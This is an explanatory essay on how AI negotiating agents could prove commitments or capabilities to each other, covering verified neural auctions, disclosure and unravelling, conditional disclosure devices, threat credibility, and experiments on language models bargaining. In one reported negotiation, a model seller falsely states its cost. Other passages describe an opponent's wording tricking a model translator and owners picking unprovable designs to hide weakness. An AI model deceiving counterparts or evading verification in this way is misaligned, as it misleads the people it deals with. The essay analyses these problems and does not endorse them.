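The ranges cover different versions of the network. Each item is worth at most 1 to a bidder, so average regret is around 1% or less of the most a bidder could gain. In the auctions with two items and one or two bidders, ordinary searches for profitable lies found only 53% to 84% of the regret on average, so testing alone had understated how much bidders could gain by lying.

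Each certificate covers every lie that one bidder could tell, but only for one set of true values. Curry and colleagues checked 1,000 random sets of values for the smaller auctions and 250 for the larger ones, and in a few cases regret was about 0.1. Even low regret can distort results. The one-bidder networks earned between 0.568 and 0.593 on average, above the 0.55 maximum for any strategy-proof auction in that setting.

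Later work achieved exact guarantees. In *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024), a network gives each bidder a menu of bundles and prices that depends only on the other bids. The bidder then gets the option that is best for it according to its own bid. Lying can't improve the menu, so the auction is strategy-proof without any proof about the weights. But two bidders might choose the same item. Wang and colleagues prevent this by adjusting the prices with integer programs after training, using safety margins to cover values between the ones they check. They applied the method to auctions with up to eight bidders and ten items.

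*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) proves strategy-proofness for all bids at once in single-item auctions. Such an auction is strategy-proof if a winner who raises its bid still wins, and if the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. The paper's integer programs search all possible bids for an exception. If they find one, Guo and colleagues can train the network on it or raise the winner's price to a level above which no bid would lose.

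Their networks have just two hidden layers of 20 units each and handle up to five bidders. With 50 units per layer and five bidders, the proof took 21 to 100 minutes. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, still describe formal verification as hard to scale.

With five bidders, the small networks earned on average 0.87% less than an upper limit on revenue. Guo and colleagues also tested networks that were monotone by construction, and the best of these earned 3.3% less than the limit. Such networks cannot lower one bidder's price when another bids more, even if the higher bid suggests that the first bidder values the item less. In this case, proving the property after training allowed more revenue than building it in.

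A negotiating agent could use a network this small to decide which offers to accept, and a language model to handle the conversation. The proof would then cover the network's decisions but not the rest of the agent.

### Gaps around the rule

Suppose B offers 62 for the machine but wants a free warranty that will cost A 5. The offer is worth 57 to A, but a rule that checks only the price accepts it. The rule therefore has to calculate the value of the whole package, including delivery, late payment and the right to return the machine. It also has to reject any term not on its list. Nguyen and colleagues' formula covers only the freight rate, and they leave terms such as pickup times and payment conditions to later work.

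Even a complete list needs a value for each term. The warranty costs 5 only if A has correctly estimated how often the machine breaks down. If the network supplies that estimate, A must also prove that the estimate is never too low. Language models have accepted loss-making contracts after misjudging uncertain demand. A fixed table of cautious values avoids relying on the network's estimates, but it makes A refuse some good deals. No list of terms covers a separate contract in which A agrees to buy something worthless from B for 10.

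Most people would rather write to an agent than fill in a form. A language model could translate their messages into structured offers, but B might find a wording that offers 58 and that the model translates as 85. To rule this out, A would have to prove that the model never overstates an offer, whatever B writes. This is again a hard claim about every input to a language model, and it isn't exact until someone defines what an ambiguous message offers.

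A doesn't need this proof if only the structured offer is legally binding. The translator fills in the form, B signs it, and the rule checks the signed version. If the translator misreads 58 as 85, B will refuse to sign, so the mistake may lose A the deal but can't produce one below 60. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) similarly gives its bargaining agents separate functions for making offers and sending messages.

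Outgoing messages need the same treatment. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, fixed rules chose the simulated opponent's price, and a language model instructed never to change that price wrote the message around it. The model might still change the price or add a promise, such as free installation. Such a promise should not be binding unless it appears on the signed form.

The proof also covers only one version of the program and only the deals made through it. A's owner could install a new version, run a second agent without the rule, or phone B and sell the machine for 50. If B expects this, it has a reason to wait. To prevent this, A could make a sale valid only with a digital signature that only the fixed program can produce. B would then have to trust the hardware or the third party that guards the signing key, because no proof about the weights can show that the key is safe.

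### What B learns about A

If A closes these gaps, it has proved a binding strategic commitment to refuse anything below 60. A sale at 55 might still be good for A, since a seller with costs of only 20 could install the same rule.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, similarly distinguish promises that others can check by watching what happens, such as never to take a certain action, from promises to act on a particular set of preferences. Showing that a representative keeps the second kind seems to require a close look at how it makes decisions. The first kind may not need cryptography, since courts or the fear of a bad reputation can enforce it. For example, A could sign a contract to pay a large penalty if it ever sells below 60. But a secret sale at 55 might suit both A and B, and then neither would report it. A rule that blocks the sale would still work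 because it does not depend on a report.

Such rules are easy to prove, and they protect A from any wording that might trick its network. They can also prevent some fights. In the running example, B's offer of 26 led to a fight because B underestimated A's odds. If A had proved that it would refuse anything below 45, B could have offered 46 without knowing why A would refuse less.

However, A could instead set the threshold at 69. B would still do slightly better by accepting 31 than by fighting, so the rule would work just as well, even though 69 is unrelated to what a fight is worth to A.

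### When both sides fix their demands

B can install a rule too. Suppose A's rule is to refuse any share below 69, and B's is to keep at least 50. The demands add up to 119, so no split satisfies both, and the two sides fight even though both proofs are valid. A gets 45 on average and B gets 30, though an even split would have given each 50.

A may have had good reason to take this risk. Suppose A had to fix its rule before seeing B's, and believed that B would either insist on 50 or accept anything better than a fight. A demand of 50 would get A 50 in both cases. A demand of 69 would get 69 if B was flexible and 45 if it was not. If q is the chance that B insists on 50, the higher demand is better on average when

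69(1 − q) + 45q > 50,

which is true whenever q is below about 79%. A could therefore think a fight more likely than not and still gain on average by demanding 69.

Clifton argues that better proofs do not solve this problem, because agents will sometimes have to commit without knowing what others have done. Making strategic commitments easier could make such clashes more common. As a partial remedy, Clifton suggests that agents promise to try a second bargaining process if their first demands are incompatible, and a third if the second fails. But if the second process is too generous, both sides have less reason to moderate their first demands.

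Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a way to make clashes less damaging without changing what each side has reason to demand. In their example, two countries dispute a sea passage, and each can send its navy or just announce a claim. If both announce, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10.

The countries agree in advance to write their choices on paper and then carry out a milder version of the result, using a lottery where necessary. The milder version turns every payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so two announcements are worth 3.2 to each country, a single navy gives 5 and 2, and two navies give −4 each. The paper gives −5.5 for the last case, which does not fit its formula, whereas an equal chance of war and joint control would give −4. No outcome is worse for either country than before.

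Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that each country will write down whatever it would otherwise have done, because the new payoffs are a rescaled copy of the old ones. Two stubborn countries will still clash, but they will lose less. A and B would have to agree on such a clause before fixing their rules, because they couldn't add it afterward.

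## How one-sided proof changes a bargain

B can also draw conclusions from what A leaves unproved. If a proof takes little compute and A proves only that its network wins at least 500 of 1,000 simulated fights, B will suspect that the real number is not much higher. B can sometimes use this reasoning to infer facts that A cannot prove, but only when A would have liked to prove more.

### Why silence gives a seller away

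The classic argument concerns what sellers disclose about their products when buyers can verify the claims. It comes from Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

In Milgrom's model, a seller can conceal a fact or be vague about it, but cannot misreport it. Buyers purchase more when they expect a better product. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume average quality, so the sellers with the best products would prove their quality. Buyers would then expect less of the silent sellers, so the next best would prove their quality too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers end up assuming that a seller withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

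The argument requires that disclosure cost nothing and that buyers can tell when a seller is holding something back.

### Agents that can prove only lower bounds

Suppose A's strength is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, and only A knows which. An agent can prove "at least s" for any s up to its own strength, but it can't prove any upper bound. The more strength B expects, the more it offers, so A wants to look strong. The argument then runs as follows:

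1. If nobody proved anything, B would expect a strength of 2.5. An agent of strength 4 does better by proving "at least 4".
2. A silent agent must now have strength 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2. An agent of strength 3 therefore proves "at least 3". B concludes that its strength is exactly 3, because an agent of strength 4 would have proved more.
3. The remaining silent agents average 1.5, so an agent of strength 2 proves "at least 2".
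4. Only agents of strength 1 stay silent, and B knows it.

No agent can gain by proving less than its full strength, because B would then think it weaker, and no agent can prove more. B therefore ends up knowing every agent's exact strength. Nobody proves an upper bound, but B infers it from A's wish to look strong.

If A wants to look weak, the argument fails. An agent of strength 1 would like to prove "at most 1" but can't, and the stronger agents don't want to prove their strength. So every agent stays silent, and B's estimate stays at 2.5.

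An agent of strength 2 would do better by proving "at least 2" only if B responded by lowering its estimate below 2.5. But then agents of strength 3 and 4 would prove it too. The average strength of the agents proving it would be 3, so B would have been wrong to lower its estimate.

This hurts the agents that really are weak. If B will disarm only when it expects a strength of 2 or less, it will not disarm for anyone, even an agent of strength 1.

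### When B does not know whether A has a proof

Unravelling can also fail if B is unsure whether A can prove anything, an exception DiGiovanni and Clifton credit to a 1985 paper by Dye. A's network might be too large for existing provers, for example, or A might never have installed the software.

Suppose agents want to look strong, but half of them, whatever their strength, can't produce a proof. Agents of strength 3 and 4 that have proofs use them, and everyone else stays silent. Out of every eight agents, six are then silent: two of strength 1, two of strength 2, one of strength 3 and one of strength 4. Their average strength is

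(2 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 + 4) / 6 = 13/6 ≈ 2.17.

An agent of strength 2 that has a proof hides it and passes for an agent without one, because showing it would lower B's estimate from 2.17 to 2. An agent of strength 3 shows its proof, because that raises the estimate from 2.17 to 3. No agent has a reason to change. If only agents of strength 1 hid their proofs, the agents showing none would average 2.2, and agents of strength 2 would want to join them. If agents of strengths 1, 2 and 3 all hid their proofs, the average would be about 2.29, and agents of strength 3 would do better to show theirs.

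| True strength | B's estimate if agents want to look strong and all have proofs | If agents want to look weak | If agents want to look strong but half have no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 with a proof, 2.17 without |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 with a proof, 2.17 without |

Strong agents without proofs lose the most. B mistakes an agent of strength 4 for one of about 2, and may offer it so little that the agent prefers to fight, which is the danger Fearon described.

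Agents of strength 2 hide only if more than a third of all agents lack proofs. If the share falls to a tenth, only agents of strength 1 hide, and B's estimate of a silent agent drops to about 1.46. So when proofs become easier to produce, B's estimate falls even for agents that don't use them. The owner of a weak agent also gains a reason to choose a design that no prover can handle, since B may then accept the excuse that no proof is available.

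### When B has only a few choices

In the examples so far, a slightly higher estimate always brings a slightly better offer, but in many conflicts B can only concede or refuse. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that a strong sender may then be content to be grouped with weaker ones, as long as the receiver makes the choice the sender wants.

Suppose B concedes if it expects the agent's strength to be at least 3. Agents of strength 2, 3 and 4 could all prove only that their strength is at least 2. Their average strength is 3, so B concedes to all of them. An agent of strength 4 has no reason to prove more, because B is already conceding. B therefore concedes to agents of strength 2, which it would not do if it knew their strength.

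The same game can also end with A revealing its exact strength. If B assumes that an agent that proves only "at least 2" has a strength of exactly 2, agents of strength 3 and 4 will prove more. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) shows that such games can have an equilibrium in which the sender, here A, reveals everything, one in which it hides much more, and others in between. So even if A can prove any true fact about itself, B can't count on A to do so.

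### Strength, refusal and harmlessness

For unravelling to work, A must be able to prove claims in the direction it wants B's beliefs to move.

| What A wants B to believe | The proof A needs | Whether A can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A is strong. | "At least this strong" | Usually, from runs or a sampled score |
| A refuses low offers. | "Refuses everything below this price" | Rarely for a large trained network, easily for a fixed rule |
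| A is harmless. | "At most this strong" | Only in special cases |

As with strength, a seller that refuses every offer below 60 also refuses every offer below 50, so if sellers could prove these claims about their networks, each could prove any threshold up to its own. Sellers want to look as stubborn as possible, so the most stubborn would prove their thresholds first. The next most stubborn would then prove theirs to avoid being mistaken for sellers with lower thresholds, and so on down. But no seller can prove such a claim about a large language model, so B learns nothing from the lack of a proof.

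Once any seller can easily install a fixed rule and prove it, B may suspect that a seller without one would accept less. That suspicion would push sellers to prove their rules, which reveals the thresholds they chose but not their costs. It would also push sellers to install rules they would otherwise have avoided, which makes incompatible demands more likely.

To show that it is harmless, A needs to prove an upper bound on its strength, and even a rough bound helps. Suppose agents are equally likely to have strength 1, 2, 3 or 4, all want to look weak, and those of strength 1 and 2 can prove "at most 2". Those agents will all prove it, so B's estimate of their strength falls to 1.5 and its estimate for the silent agents rises to 3.5. If B disarms at an estimate of 2 or less, it now disarms for half of the agents instead of none. Limits that follow from a network's size or training could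 provide such bounds when they concern the danger B fears, such as a stolen database.

### Who gains from a proof

A may have little reason to prove even a favourable fact. In the running example, B underestimates A's odds and the two sides fight. Proving those odds would raise A's payoff only from 45 to 46, but B's from 30 to 54.

B gets nearly all of the benefit because it makes the only offer and offers no more than it must. If A made the only offer, it could ask for about 49 while B believed A's odds were 0.4, and for 69 once B knew the truth. The proof would then be worth 20 to A.

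*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses situations in which the informed side gains nothing from full disclosure, because the other side would use the information to offer it terms no better than walking away. Such games have many possible outcomes, and in some of them the informed side is worse off than if it had no evidence to show, because others can hold its silence against it.

### An army with a weak point

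When A gains so little from proof, a small drawback is enough to stop A from disclosing. DiGiovanni and Clifton's example of a country that keeps inspectors out shows how this can lead to war. They work through the conditions in an earlier version of their paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022).

Let A be the country with the secret and B its neighbour, which makes one offer. A's chance of winning is 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. With the costs used before, 15 for A and 10 for B, a strong A accepts 45 and a weak A accepts 25. B offers only 25 if its estimate q of the chance that A is strong satisfies

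q < (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4 + 0.10 + 0.15) ≈ 0.44.

Suppose q is 0.3. B offers 25, and if A is strong, it refuses and they fight.

A also has a weak point in one of two places, and B doesn't know which. Suppose that if B makes a sneak attack on the right place, B gains 5 and A loses 20, but if B attacks the wrong place, B loses 8. B would lose 1.5 on average by guessing, so it does not attack.

If a strong A let the inspectors in, B would offer it 45 and A would accept, but B would also attack the weak point the inspectors found, leaving A with 25. A gets 45 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out. The war leaves B with 30, although B could have kept 55 by offering 45.

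The same difficulty could arise with neural networks. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of an agent that can prove something about itself only by sharing all its weights. If the network has no cleanly separated parts, the other side could search those weights for weaknesses.

### Disclosure on condition

A would let the inspectors in if B first bound itself not to misuse what they found. But B may not want to promise a generous split before it knows that A is strong, and if each side waits for the other, the inspection never takes place.

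DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this circle by having each side submit a "device" that reads the other side's device and then decides whether to disclose and how to act. If B's device is the one A expects, A's device discloses everything and both carry out an agreed plan. Otherwise, A's device punishes B and discloses nothing, because the punishment may work only while B remains uncertain.

In the example, the plan could forbid the sneak attack and give A a share equal to its chance of winning, 60 if it is strong and 40 if it is weak. If A is strong, it gets 60 instead of 45, and B gets 40 instead of 30. The plan works only if inspection reveals A's true strength, because otherwise a weak A would claim to be strong.

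DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, meaning a result about which outcomes rational players could sustain. With these devices, an outcome is an equilibrium if and only if some joint plan can produce it and it gives each side, on average, at least what that side could secure even if the others tried to keep its payoff as low as possible.

The theorem does not determine which outcome the sides will choose. Under the 60–40 plan, B averages 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54. B may reject that plan because it averages 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 75 = 61.5 by offering 25 and risking war. A plan that gives A 50 if it is strong and 26 if it is weak would average 66.8 for B and leave both kinds of A better off than before. The theorem covers both plans, but the two sides could still fail to agree on either.

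Devices that look for an exact match are also fragile, since a harmless difference in the code counts as a breach. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore describe programs that simulate one another instead. Each program cooperates if the other would cooperate with it. To stop the simulations from going on forever, the programs cooperate without checking with a small probability ε. This makes them slightly exploitable. A side that deviates can gain at most

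u × ((1 − ε)^(−2) − 1),

where u is the highest payoff available to anyone. For ε = 0.01 and u = 100, this is about 2.

### What the theorem assumes about proof

The theorem assumes that each side can prove its exact type, meaning all of its relevant private information. In the example with four strengths, a proof of "at least 3" leaves both 3 and 4 possible, so only an agent of strength 4 could prove its exact type.

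Lower bounds may be enough anyway when A claims to be strong. Suppose the plan gives A a larger share the more strength it proves. An agent of strength 3 can't prove 4 and has no reason to stop at 2, so it gets the share meant for strength 3. But if the plan rewards A for being harmless, every agent will prove as little as possible, and a conditional promise doesn't help.

Both sides must also show that the code they share controls what they do. If B can read A's code, it may also be able to read A's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from the private information, or using Clifton's proposal to let copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed box. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything the devices had not agreed to disclose.

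*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* makes a practical objection.

The 2025 paper points out that agents may be unable or unwilling to reveal their strategies or source code, and that devices from different developers may not work together. DiGiovanni and Clifton had already accepted much of this in 2023, when they wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency, and that independently trained networks might not understand each other's promises unless their developers had coordinated.

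### Proving strength without the weak point

If A could prove its strength and nothing else, it would not need conditional disclosure. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that unravelling would then work again, because a strong A would prove its strength and B would conclude that a silent A is weak. Clifton adds that limiting a disclosure in this way may be difficult.

One way for A to prove its strength without revealing where it is weak is a zero-knowledge proof that discloses only a test score, but the choice of tests still matters. If B could ask for separate scores on 500 attacks in the north and 500 in the south, the lower score would show where A is weaker. The two sides should agree on a single mixed set of tests and reveal only the total. B must also know that A can produce the proof. Otherwise, a weak A can withhold it and pass for an agent that has no proof to give.

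Agents sometimes withhold information even when they have no weak point to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a contest in which two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, whoever wins, much as both sides pay for an arms race. Each firm's value for the prize is a random number between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, and a firm with value s bids s²/2. A firm with value 0.8 bids 0.32, wins 80% of the time and gains 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.32 on average.

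With conditional disclosure, both firms could reveal their values and agree that the one with the lower value bids nothing. The other would win with a tiny bid, so the firm with value 0.8 would gain nearly 0.64 on average. But the firms would have to prove how much they want the prize, and such a claim about resolve is much harder to prove than a test score.

### What language models do with each other's private values

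The theory assumes that both sides use information rationally. *Who Should Know What?*, from November 2026, reports how ten language models bargained when their prompts truthfully stated some of the other side's private values. In most of the experiments, each model played against copies of itself.

In one experiment, a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value bargained over a single item. The researchers chose 15 pairs of costs and values that made a deal possible and ran each pair twice, once with each side starting, for 30 negotiations per condition. The agents exchanged two, four or six messages. With "coarse" information, they knew only whether a profitable price existed, and with "full" information, they knew both the cost and the value.

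Full information helped some models reach agreement. With four messages, GPT-5.1's rate of agreement rose from 70% to 93.3%, and with six messages, Grok 4.7's rose from 80% to 100%. But the deals became much less equal. The study scores a deal at price p, with cost c and value v, as

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²,

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if one side gets everything. Among completed deals, the average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.89 to 0.17 for Grok 4.7. Not every model reacted this way. When failed negotiations count as 0, full information raised the average score in the six-message version for seven of the ten models.

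With only two messages, one side makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it, as in the running example. GPT-5.1 sellers that made the offer got 68.8% of the gains with coarse information and 97.3% with full information. When they received the offer, their share was 27.4% with coarse information and 0.4% with full information. Roughly as the theory predicts, the side making the offer pushes the other almost to its walk-away point.

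Disclosure helped most consistently when there was little room for a deal. In tests that paired different models, full information improved the average score for all six pairings when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost by 15 or less. The gains ranged from 7.7 to 77.7 points out of 100, but their size is uncertain because this group contained only five pairs of costs and values.

In one failed negotiation without disclosure, a seller with a cost of 22.4 falsely said that 25 was below its cost, and asked for 34. The buyer, whose value was 26.6, said that 26 was the best it could do. This was nearly true, but the seller could not check it and rejected the offer.

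Full information did more harm in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time, and the rules matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. A pair traded only if the buyer's bid was at least the seller's price. The agents knew how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked under coarse information, and the exact numbers under full information.

| Model | Share of possible gains achieved with coarse information | With full information |
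|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Nine of the ten models did worse with full information. Sellers asked for more above their costs, and with most models, buyers bid further below their values, so some profitable trades failed. The agents could not revise their prices. Two sides that know exactly how much the other can give up may both demand most of it, and in a conflict, that could lead to a fight.

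These experiments test what agents do with information they already have, not whether they would choose to disclose it. None of the agents could prove anything or draw conclusions from another agent's refusal to offer proof. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, and models that reason more carefully might behave differently.

### Whether better proofs would encourage threats

Clifton objects that making strategic commitments more credible could encourage agents to make more threats, which could increase the overall losses from conflict.

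Suppose A can install a rule that attacks B unless B pays 20. The attack would cost A 5 and B 40. If B pays with probability r, A gains on average

20r − 5(1 − r) = 25r − 5,

which is positive when r is above 0.2. If A's threats are hard to believe and B would pay only 10% of the time, A does not make them, and nobody gets hurt. If somewhat better proof raises that chance to 30%, A makes the threat and has to carry it out 70% of the time. Each attack destroys 45 in total, so the average damage is 31.5. If B pays 90% of the time, the average damage falls to 4.5, though B usually loses 20. An improvement in proof can therefore make things worse even if perfect proof would prevent every attack.

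An opponent can also use true statements to steer a cautious player into a worse outcome. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) describes a player who picks the option with the best guaranteed payoff. Depending on the opponent's reply, going left gives this player 0 or 2, and going right gives 1 or 3. The player goes right, and the opponent's best reply gives the player 3. But if the opponent first proves that it would answer left with the move that gives the player 2, left guarantees 2 and right only 1. The player then goes left and gets 2 instead of 3, while the opponent's payoff rises from 2 to 3.

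Artemov and Prud'homme prove that in a game where each side makes n two-way choices, the opponent needs at most n such disclosures to bring about any outcome this method can reach. When n is ten, the game has about a million possible endings, and ten disclosures could be enough. The method depends on the player being extremely cautious, and a player who could predict the opponent's best reply would have gone right.

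Proof can protect B as well. If B expects agents that can carry out an attack to prove it, weak agents can no longer bluff. B can also install a rule never to pay in response to a threat, and prove it the way a seller proves a minimum price. If A sees this proof before making its threat, A expects to lose 5 and has no reason to go ahead. If A has already installed its own rule, B refuses to pay and A attacks.
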